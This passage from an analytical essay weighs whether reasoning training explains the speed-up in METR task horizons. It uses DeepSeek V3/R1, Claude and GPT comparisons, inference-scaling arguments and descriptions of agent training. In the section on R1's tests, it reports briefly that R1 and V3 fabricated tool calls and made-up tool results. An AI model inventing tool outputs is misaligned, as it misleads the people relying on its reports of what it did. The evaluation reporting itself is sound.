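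GPT-4 may have been unusually far above the old trend, in which case the slow year and the fast year that followed are both consistent with that trend. Between GPT-4 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, horizons doubled about every eight months on average, no faster than METR's original estimate. Alternatively, developers may have changed something else in 2024, such as how they trained models to write code. That change would have lengthened horizons before reasoning training did, and it might have kept lengthening them afterward.

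The growth among reasoning models is harder to explain as catching up. From o1-preview in September 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the longest horizon grew from 22 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 3.7 doublings in just over 14 months, or about one every four months. The rate depends heavily on the two models chosen, especially since Opus 4.5's horizon is so uncertain.

### How much growth is above the old trend

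The change in slope roughly indicates how much reasoning training could have contributed. If growth becomes k times as fast, (k − 1)/k of the later doublings are beyond what the old trend would have produced. If growth becomes twice as fast, for example, half of the later doublings would have happened anyway at the old pace.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that growth in METR's series became 40% faster, which means that 29% of the later doublings were beyond what the old trend would have produced. The growth rates in *METR Time Horizons*, tenfold a year compared with threefold, imply a share of 52%. If reasoning models' growth is two to three times as fast, as Epoch AI found in April 2026, the share is 50–67%.

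The strong claim is true only if reasoning training accounts for more than half of the doublings. On these figures, that is possible only toward the upper end of the range, and only if it caused nearly all of the speed-up. Its share could be higher if the old sources of growth were running out, because horizons would then have fallen below the old trend without reasoning training. Its share could be lower if agent training or another change from the same period caused much of the speed-up.

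### Whether deduction depth rose at the same time

Nothing comparable to METR's series exists for deduction depth, so researchers can't fit a break to it at all.

The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's mathematics index, which puts models from before and after reasoning training on one scale. Separate trend lines for the two groups predicted the scores best, as they did for task horizons. OpenAI's AIME results also show a large gain with o1, its first reasoning model. But mathematics scores also depend on knowledge and careful arithmetic, so a model could improve a great deal on the AIME without being able to follow a longer chain of dependent steps.

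Mathematical ability, which we use as a rough stand-in for deductive depth, jumped with the first reasoning models. Task horizons showed no clear jump at that point but grew faster over the following year. Mediation would explain this order if agents needed time to benefit from deeper deduction, perhaps because the earliest reasoning models used tools poorly. A common cause would also explain it if the effect on agents grew as developers expanded reasoning training. The order may also be a coincidence, since agent training may have lengthened horizons in 2025 after reasoning training had improved mathematics.

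Tracking the task horizons of models working without written reasoning might help to separate these. Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months* describes an analysis of such horizons on the forum LessWrong. If their growth had sped up as much as that of METR's horizons, longer chains of thought could not be the main reason for the steeper trend. These horizons would not measure deduction depth itself, since models follow much longer deductions when they write out their steps.

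A proper series of depth measurements would date the gain in depth much better than mathematics scores do, but the date when the task-horizon trend steepened would still be uncertain by many months. The measurements could show that the two gains fell within about a year of each other, which is consistent with all three explanations. Showing that one gain came a few months before the other would also require much more precise horizon estimates for the models of 2024.

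## Models whose reasoning and agent gains differ

Comparing individual models avoids having to determine when the trend changed. If reasoning training lengthens task horizons, a model that reasons much better after such training should also be a much better agent. DeepSeek's R1 reasoned much better but was not a much better agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet became a far better agent without long chains of thought.

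### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

V3 and R1 share a base model, so comparing them is the closest thing to a public experiment on reasoning training. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from March 2025, estimates V3's horizon at just under 33 minutes and R1's at just over 35, a gain of less than a tenth of a doubling. In June 2025, using a different set of tasks, METR estimated 18.5 minutes for V3 and 26.9 for R1, a gain of about half a doubling.

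The 95% intervals for the June estimates overlap widely, at 9 to 35 minutes for V3 and 14 to 51 for R1. If the errors were independent, the true difference could be anything from a loss of 0.8 doublings to a gain of 1.9. The real range is probably narrower because both models attempted the same tasks, but it could still include zero. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. V3's estimate fell by 0.8 doublings between March and June, which is more than the gap between the two models.

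DeepSeek later released revised versions of both models, and the gap between their 50% horizons was similar, at 23.1 minutes for V3 and 31.2 for R1. But if we require success 80% of the time, the original R1 barely beats the original V3, at 4.3 minutes to 3.9, and the revised R1 does worse than the revised V3, at 3.8 minutes to 5.3. If reasoning training had simply made every step more reliable, it should have lengthened the 80% horizon by the same factor as the 50% horizon. These short horizons are very uncertain, though, and the revised R1's interval runs from 1 to 11 minutes.

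R1 did little better than V3 on RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning. Given 16 hours per problem, R1 performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* puts V3 at the 24th percentile with eight hours per problem.

R1's gains on other tests depended on the kind of work. METR points out that R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, which both use problems from programming contests. It gained only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix reported bugs in real software projects, and 3 on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages.

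With the usual slope of 0.6, raising success from 46.5% to 53.5% takes roughly half a doubling of the horizon, and raising it from 35% to 65% takes roughly two. The 7-point gain on SWE-bench Verified therefore matches the half doubling in the June data, so the small gain as an agent isn't peculiar to one set of tasks. The 30-point gain on LiveCodeBench probably corresponds to less than two doublings, because METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that success there falls more steeply as problems get longer.

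### Why the tests may understate R1's gain

R1 had no built-in support for function calling, the structured format a model uses to output tool calls for its scaffold to run. METR instead prompted it to write commands as marked blocks of code. R1 sometimes wrote no command at all, or several at once. Its chain of thought sometimes included a fake tool call with a made-up result.

R1 was also bad at recovering from mistakes. It would try repeatedly to debug its own code and fail, when starting again might have worked better. This matters because Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. DeepSeek's training had taught R1 to catch errors in its own reasoning, but this evidently did not carry over well to errors that appeared when it ran a program.

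However, V3 had similar problems. METR also had V3 write its commands as blocks of code. V3 invented tool results, repeated failed actions many times and made simple arithmetic errors when reading its scores. It behaved more like a chatbot than an agent. The lack of function calling can explain the small gap only if it hurt R1 more than V3.

METR may not have found the best way to run either model. In March, less than a week of adjustments to the scaffold noticeably improved R1's results on practice tasks. For the June estimates, METR spent only about one workday on each model. According to METR's *Evaluation reports*, DeepSeek was not involved in these tests, while OpenAI and Anthropic worked with METR on tests of several of their models.

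In the March tests, the scaffold also removed R1's earlier chains of thought from the record given to it at each step. This was among the changes that improved R1's results on the practice tasks, although Qwen3 models have done slightly better on other tests when they kept theirs. A shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation, because R1 could use 8 million tokens per run and V3 2 million, and METR expected neither to benefit much from more.

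METR speculates that basic agent training could make R1 a much better agent, and it had said the same of V3. If reasoning training helps more once a model can use tools properly, half a doubling understates its effect on models with both kinds of training. This comparison can't test that because neither model had much agent training.

### Two doublings with long reasoning and two without

OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more over earlier models than R1 did over V3. The table shows horizons from METR's June 2025 data and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI.

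| Models compared | Months apart | Horizon in minutes | Doublings | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (March 2025) to R1 (May 2025) | 2 | 23.1 to 31.2 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 | 9.2 to 39.2 | 2.1 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 8 | 6.4 to 29.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 29.0 to 54.2 | 0.9 | 7.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not write long chains of thought before it answers, yet its time horizon improved on Claude 3 Opus's by about as much as o1's improved on GPT-4o's. Both gains are large relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. The intervals for the two Claude models don't overlap, and those for the two OpenAI models barely do. On the larger Time Horizon 1.1 task set, OpenAI's gain is about 2.7 doublings and Anthropic's about 2.3, so it isn't clear which was bigger.

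The two Claude models ran in the same scaffold, but GPT-4o and o1 ran in different ones, so some of o1's gain could come from its scaffold. A scaffold can make a large difference to a horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's main scaffold and less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex, a difference of at least 1.4 doublings, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

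Neither company has disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to know what caused the gains. OpenAI has not said whether o1 shares a base model with GPT-4o. Anthropic may have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet a better base model, more agent training, or outcome-based reinforcement learning on code that did not teach it to think at length. Sonnet's gain shows that a model can improve this much as an agent without learning to write long chains of thought, but not that it can do so without reinforcement learning.

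The next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can think at length before it answers. It scored 7.5 ECI points higher than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same gain that model had made over Claude 3 Opus. But its horizon grew by only 0.9 doublings, compared with 2.2 for the earlier step. The doubling time of Anthropic's horizons rose from about 3.5 months to about 4.5, so adding long reasoning did not visibly speed up Anthropic's progress on agent tasks.

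That comparison needs care because the growth from 6.4 to 29.0 minutes falls entirely within Fithian's range of about 2 to 30 minutes, where a modest improvement in ability could have produced all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon extended beyond that range, and each doubling above about 30 minutes probably takes more ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ran in a different scaffold, and each ECI score is uncertain by several points.

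The same point makes R1's result look worse. V3 and the original R1 both fall in the range where doublings seem easy to achieve, yet R1 gained only half a doubling.

### Strong reasoners with short horizons

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model that does well at mathematics, but its horizon was only about 39 minutes. Epoch AI gives the June 2025 version an ECI score of 146.2, higher than Claude Opus 4 (143.1) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.6), but those models had longer horizons, at about 86 and 54 minutes respectively. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, almost the same as Gemini, and its horizon of 92 minutes was more than twice as long.

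Something similar happened in November 2025, when Google and Anthropic released new models within a week of each other. Gemini 3 Pro had the higher ECI score, 154.0 to Claude Opus 4.5's 149.9. On the larger task set, Gemini 3 Pro's horizon was 3 hours 57 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 5 hours 20 minutes. The difference in horizons is well within the margin of error, but it is in the same direction as before.

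Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for this pattern across many models. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captures about half of the variation and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others.

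Models score high on the second component if they do better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general ability would predict. The component's largest positive weight is on The Agent Company, where models do office work, and its largest negative weights include the one on FrontierMath's hardest problems. A colleague of the analyst recognized the pattern as "Claude", which explains the title. Anthropic made the five models that score highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that score lowest.

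Reasoning training does not seem to explain why some of those ten models do better at agent work and others at mathematics. The Anthropic group includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, and Claude Opus 4, which can think at length. The OpenAI group includes the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini, as well as two versions of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Developers' priorities seem to explain the split better, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has focused on coding agents.

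The second component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The method also forces the components to be uncorrelated, so the second component's opposite signs for agent tasks and mathematics don't show that training a model on one makes it worse at the other. GPT-5 had the lowest score on the second component but the longest time horizon of any model when it came out, so strong overall ability can apparently make up for a profile that leans away from agent tasks.

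### What a general factor can and cannot show

A common cause would make reasoning and agent scores rise and fall together, so a strong general factor might seem to support one. Several analyses have found such a factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three separate factors, including one for reasoning, but also a 2024 analysis in which a single factor explained 66% of the variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

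But the general factor predates reasoning models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models from different periods using four tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The first factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. Larger models and better data could have produced the earlier correlation without reasoning training.

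The fall to 64% is very weak evidence that reasoning training improved some abilities and left others behind, because Krakauer had only four models for the last period. The best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests by then, so the remaining differences in those scores are mostly noise. None of the four tests involves acting as an agent.

Release dates can also inflate correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for different kinds of test (0.68) as for the same kind (0.79). However, it warns that a test covering models from many years will correlate with almost anything. METR's horizons run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and any sensible test would rank those two models the same way. Horizons would therefore correlate strongly with mathematics scores even if mathematics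 and agent work had nothing in common except that developers kept improving both.

Growth rates also can't show whether the gains share a cause. METR estimated that horizons doubled about every three months on a mock version of the AIME and about every four months on its own software tasks. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were far shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. A single cause could produce such similar rates, but so could developers working on every kind of task at once.

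Comparing models from the same period is a better test, and it shows a weaker connection. *APTBench* (2025) reports that general benchmarks predict agent performance poorly, although a few models do well on every agent benchmark. This is partly because leading models scored nearly the same on the general tests but differed widely as agents, which would hide a real relationship.

*From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) finds pairs of models with similar mathematics scores but clearly different agent abilities, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 also has a longer horizon, at 6 hours 34 minutes compared with 3 hours 57 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper suggests that specialized training in mathematics may somewhat weaken agent skills. That would be a serious objection to a common cause, but the evidence comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many other ways.

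### Steps executed and horizon in four models

The running-total task tests a skill closer to agent work than contest mathematics does, so it might predict horizons better. Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps each of four leading 2025 models could carry out in one turn. *AI Doubling Rate*, which reproduces METR's data, gives horizons for the same models.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Task horizon | Release in 2025 |
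|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 2.3 hours | August |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1.2 hours | May |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1.8 hours | July |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 39.5 minutes | June |

The two rankings agree except that Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 are swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. With only four models, a random order would match the horizon ranking at least this well one time in six (4 of 24 possible orders). Ranking the models from newest to oldest predicts the horizon ranking equally well, also with one swap.

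The gaps between models are also smaller in task horizon than in the number of steps they can carry out. GPT-5 carried out 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its horizon was only 3.5 times as long. R1 also carried out far more steps than V3, though V3 had to answer without thinking, and R1's horizon was only about 1.5 times as long. Carrying out more steps may well help an agent, but most of the advantage seems to disappear on real tasks.

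### What this means for the two claims

R1's gain of half a doubling fits the weak claim but is not good enough evidence to establish it for task horizons. The strong claim is harder to support, because reasoning training would have to account for more than 1.8 of the about 3.7 doublings in the longest horizon between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Later models probably had much more reasoning training than R1, but more training of the same kind may not be enough if each further gain takes several times as much computation as the last.

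The strong claim could still hold if reasoning training helps much more when combined with agent training. R1 had a lot of reasoning training and little agent training, so we would expect its gain to be small in that case. We would also expect a small gain if agent training produces most of the gains and reasoning training adds a little.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain came mostly before developers released reasoning models, so it isn't direct evidence against a claim about growth since then. But it shows that improvements other than reasoning training could double horizons about every 3.5 months for a while, slightly faster than the trend among later reasoning models. If those improvements continued at a similar pace, they could also explain much of the later growth. But they may have slowed, because the easier doublings, below 30 minutes, had already happened.

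These cases weaken the claim about deduction depth much less, since R1 clearly outperformed V3 at deduction. But they count against the simplest form of mediation, because R1 should have been a much better agent than V3 if deeper deduction were enough to lengthen task horizons. A model also seems to need, at least, practice at using tools and responding to their output.

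## Better training or more thinking at run time

Reasoning training leads a model to write many more tokens every time it answers. Perhaps an older model would have done as well if it had written as much. If so, the gains come from extra test-time computation (the computation spent when a model is used), and the training itself matters much less.

To separate the effects of better training from those of more thinking at run time, researchers need to test models with and without reasoning training, each with short and long output. The table shows how far they have tested these combinations.

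| | Short output | Long output |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | Deduction: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agent tasks: horizons for both | Deduction: partly, through repeated attempts. Agent tasks: partly, through large token budgets |
| With reasoning training | Deduction: V3.2 with thinking off. Agent tasks: small tests only | Deduction: o1, R1 and later models. Agent tasks: horizons from o1-preview onward |

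Many reasoning models let users turn thinking off or set how much the model does, so a single model can fill the bottom row. For deduction, thinking nearly eliminated V3.2's errors on equality problems. For agents, the evidence comes from small tests, such as the one with Qwen3-8B and locked files. METR's public horizons don't appear to include any model tested both with and without thinking.

Testing an older model with long output is harder because the model usually stops once it has an answer. Researchers can have it attempt a problem many times or give it a large token budget as an agent, but neither method produces one long chain of thought.

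V3 is also an imperfect example of a model without reasoning training. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from a version of R1 built on an older model, V2.5. V3 had therefore already learned something from reasoning training, so comparing it with R1 probably understates the effect of that training.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI has estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. It calls this ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

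The first step is to fit an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against training computation for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. The curve gives the amount of training computation that corresponds to the reasoning model's score. The gain is that amount divided by the computation used to train the model's non-reasoning counterpart.

Suppose an ordinary model scores 50%, and the curve reaches 75% at ten times its computation and 90% at a hundred times. A reasoning model that scores 75% then has a gain of 10, and one that scores 90% has a gain of 100. On the same curve, a score of 95% would mean a gain of almost 500, so small differences in scores near 100% change the estimated gain a lot.

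Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 and o3 on the hardest MATH problems, a mock AIME, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. On GPQA Diamond, o1 at high effort had a gain of about 9. Epoch AI also compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added. The gains range from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training computation than their counterparts, so if the estimate is right, the gain was very large relative to the computation added.

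Some of these pairs may not share a base model. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, for example, in which case better pretraining would account for part of its lead over GPT-4o.

Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Epoch AI could also attribute roughly half of the gain to the change of model and half to turning on extended thinking. The two effects multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2 from each.

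Output length confounds this split. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so longer answers may explain some of the half credited to training. Extended thinking increases its output by a further factor of 10 to 20, and larger thinking budgets tend to produce larger gains. The tenfold figure therefore reflects both training and a particular amount of thinking.

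The gain also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks where it could compare pairs. The tenfold estimate comes from three tests made up of self-contained questions, so we can't convert it into doublings of the task horizon.

### Ord's division of the gain

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) uses the same data to compare the two Claude models at equal output length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets form roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of its output length. Ord measures how far 3.5 Sonnet's score falls below this line at 3.5 Sonnet's own output length. He attributes that gap to training, and the rest of the improvement, which comes from moving along the line, to longer output.

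| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's answers and cost about 30 times as much. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for longer output at every use. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) therefore expects slower progress from scaling up computation than many people had thought.

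The shares are rough because they come from one pair of models, and 3.7 Sonnet writes more than 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off, so Ord has to extend the line beyond the data. The line also can't stay straight all the way to 0% or 100%, which makes the mock AIME figure the least reliable. Ord found that longer output still contributed more when he allowed for a curve.

These shares also don't measure how much of the gain would disappear without reasoning training. Ord divides the 34-point gain on MATH by adding training first, for 6 points, and then length, for 28. Suppose that 3.5 Sonnet, with no reasoning training, had gained 5 points from writing 30 times as much. Adding length first would then give length 5 points and training 29. Both divisions total 34 points, but the causal claim is about what would have happened without the training, so the 29 is the relevant number. Ord himself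 says that the training teaches a model to use longer chains of thought productively.

The 5 points are invented, but repeated attempts at large logic puzzles and majority votes on running totals suggest that older models gain little from extra output on tasks with many steps that depend on earlier ones.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows that older models such as Llama and Gemma also improve steadily on MATH and programming contests as they use more computation, and that their curves on a logarithmic chart look much like o1's. Forethought's educated guess is that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's published data provide little evidence of this.

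### Longer tasks and higher costs

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. An agent's costs can rise because it does longer tasks, which also cost more when people do them, or because it spends more on tasks of the same length. Greenblatt calls only the second kind of increase inference scaling, and he measures it by the agent's cost as a fraction of the human cost.

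Suppose one agent does a one-hour task for $2 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $16. The cost has risen eightfold, but if people earn $100 an hour, both agents cost 2% of what a person would. Horizons could keep growing in this way without agents becoming too expensive to use.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though he thought gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception. His graphs use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but do not test it.

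His reply doesn't undermine Ord's calculation for the Claude models, because both models answered the same questions and the newer one used far more tokens on each. The reply does matter for task horizons, because the tasks have become longer.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of horizons against spending to calculate each model's hourly cost, dividing the spending it needs to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. At their cheapest, agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a person. They cost much more near their longest horizons. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks to $120 for two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350.

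Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warned that the chart covers few models and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from o1's price, which may make those models look several times more expensive than they are.

The hourly costs are probably too high for another reason. METR fits a horizon to tasks of all lengths, so successes on tasks much longer than the horizon help raise it. The spending limit must be high enough to pay for those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. On tasks of one to two hours, GPT-5's successful runs had a median cost of about $1.29, but under Ord's method a horizon in that range requires a budget of more than $10.

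In METR's data, successful runs near a model's horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend from older to newer models. Since 2024, horizons have doubled about every three months, whether we count all successes or only those that cost less than 1/32 of what a person would.

This supports Greenblatt's view, with some reservations. The costs are estimates based on token counts and list prices, and agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs raises the costs for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive.

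### Horizons at different token budgets

METR also checks whether agents would do better with more tokens. It gives each agent one large budget, then refits the horizon at smaller token counts, counting any run unfinished at that point as a failure. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, but tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. In a preliminary measurement, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, with 8 million tokens and then with 32 million, and the model's horizon barely changed.

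The horizon of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, also levels off as its token budget grows, so more tokens alone would probably not have taken it to the horizons of later models. This is the closest available test of an older agent with long output, but it is imperfect because a larger budget lets an agent take more turns without making it think longer before each one.

Ord points out that in METR's curves, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets. The later models therefore needed more tokens to show their advantage, which favors his view. But METR cautions against comparing token counts between models, because the models' scaffolds use tokens differently. An agent that knows it has a large budget may also work more slowly than it would with a small one.

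By 2026, some agents were improving while using fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index of coding-agent tests while using a third as many tokens. The cost was about the same because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token. If the higher price reflects a larger model, test-time computation fell less than the token count did.

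A large budget also doesn't make up for a weak model. In July, METR (2026) reported on agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people had already made many improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR remeasured their results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the best agents were more cost-effective than people only up to about $3,000, because their returns diminished faster. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the spending in most runs, so this mainly tested total spending rather than longer thinking.

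### How long faster growth can last

If longer output produced most of the gain, horizons should have jumped once and then returned to their old trend. Developers can't easily repeat a thirtyfold increase in output, since a second one would make each answer 900 times as expensive as it was at the start.

If reinforcement learning itself produced most of the gain, task horizons should keep growing fast while developers scale it up from a small base. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computation used for pretraining. Developers can then increase it a hundredfold while only doubling the total. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50, so growth should slow before then. Horizons would keep their extra doublings but then double at roughly the old rate. After that, developers would need another source of progress, such as AI that speeds up AI research,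 to keep growth fast.

A single jump is very unlikely to explain the growth in horizons. Starting from o1-preview's 22 minutes in September 2024, the old seven-month doubling would have led to about two hours by February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 gives about 2.6 hours, which is also below the interval. The easy range Fithian identified ends at about 30 minutes, so it can't explain the difference either.

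Growth was also faster than some forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her median forecast in January 2026 was a task horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

In late 2025, task horizons grew less at 80% reliability than at 50%. METR's 80% horizons were 26 minutes for GPT-5, about 30 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's. These estimates are too uncertain to establish a slowdown, but they are a reason not to rely on the 50% horizon alone.

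The slowdown that some forecasters expected in 2026 or 2027 has not clearly appeared. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to AI research probably explains most of the speedup.

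The public can't check much of the basis for METR's conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If METR's conclusion is right, fast growth in late 2026 is weaker evidence for reasoning training than fast growth in 2025 was.

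Growth may also be much slower on everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one.

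The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into horizons, so conversion errors could explain some of the gap. The comparison of growth rates covers only a few months, long after reasoning models arrived, so it cannot show whether those models sped up progress on this kind of work.

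## Training on agent tasks

Developers also trained models on agent tasks while teaching them to think for longer. Agent training is any post-training in which a model acts through tools over many turns. The model may imitate records of successful runs, or it may attempt tasks itself and be rewarded for success. The second method is outcome-based reinforcement learning, like R1's training, but its tasks are much closer to METR's. Agent training is therefore a direct alternative explanation for longer task horizons, unless we count it as part of reasoning training.

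### From a bug report to passing tests

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company built software repair tasks for training from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs. DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports and the code changes programmers made in response. An agent then installed the software each project needed and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept a task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that already passed. V3.2's training included 24,667 coding tasks.

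Here is an invented example of one attempt. A user reports that a calendar program crashes when someone adds a month to January 31.

1. The agent searches the project for the function that adds months and opens the file.
2. It writes a short script that adds a month to January 31. The script crashes, and the error message shows that the program tried to create the date February 31.
3. It edits the function to use the last day of the month when a date doesn't exist.
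4. It runs the project's tests. The crash is gone, but a leap-year test now fails because the edit assumes that February always has 28 days.
5. It replaces the 28 with a call to a function that looks up the length of the month. All the tests pass, and it submits the fix.
6. A separate program runs the tests that came with the human fix, along with the older ones. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

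When R1-Zero worked on a mathematics problem, it wrote every token itself and received no outside information until the end. In the repair task, the error message and the test results come from the environment, and the agent must respond to them. The training algorithm must leave this text out when it adjusts the model's probabilities, because the model did not write it. The agent's actions also have lasting effects, since a bad edit stays in the file until the agent undoes it.

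Each attempt needs its own working copy of the project, called a sandbox, so this training takes a lot of computing infrastructure. DeepSeek did little of this training for R1 because the tests were too slow. For its later model V4, it built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### One reward for a long run

The agent gets a single reward for the whole run, however many actions it took, and GRPO applies that reward equally to every token the model wrote. A successful run therefore reinforces any faulty edit along with its later correction. A failed run penalizes every action in it, even if the only mistake was a typo in the last edit.

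These errors average out because faulty edits are more common in failed runs, but this can take many attempts. Suppose that reproducing the crash first, as in step 2, raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 150 runs with this habit and 150 without it. A long run contains dozens of such choices, and each run is slow and expensive.

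Rewards are also very rare on hard tasks. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, tried giving partial credit. They showed Llama 3.3 70B a bug report and the relevant files, had it write a fix, and rewarded it according to how closely the text matched the human fix. When they rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. Partial credit worked better, though it can penalize a correct fix that happens to look different. (The model wrote each fix in one response and ran nothing, so this was not full agent training.)

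DeepSeek dealt with the problem partly by choosing its tasks. For one set of generated tasks, it kept only those that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts.

### Kimi K2, an agent without long thinking

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K2 in July 2025 without a long-thinking mode. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to use tools, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

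For the imitation stage, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,000 real tools and invented over 20,000 more. They generated thousands of agents with different sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with written criteria for success. A simulator produced the tools' responses, sometimes returning errors, and language models acted as the users. Another model judged each run, and only successful runs went into the training data. Coding tasks used real sandboxes instead of simulated tools.

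K2's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, logic puzzles and software repair, among other tasks. Each type of task had a token limit, and responses that exceeded it were penalized. K2 therefore received a good deal of outcome-based reinforcement learning without the steady growth in response length seen in R1-Zero.

The table compares K2 with the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3, which also answers without long thinking.

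| Test | V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, using tools | 38.8% | 65.8% |
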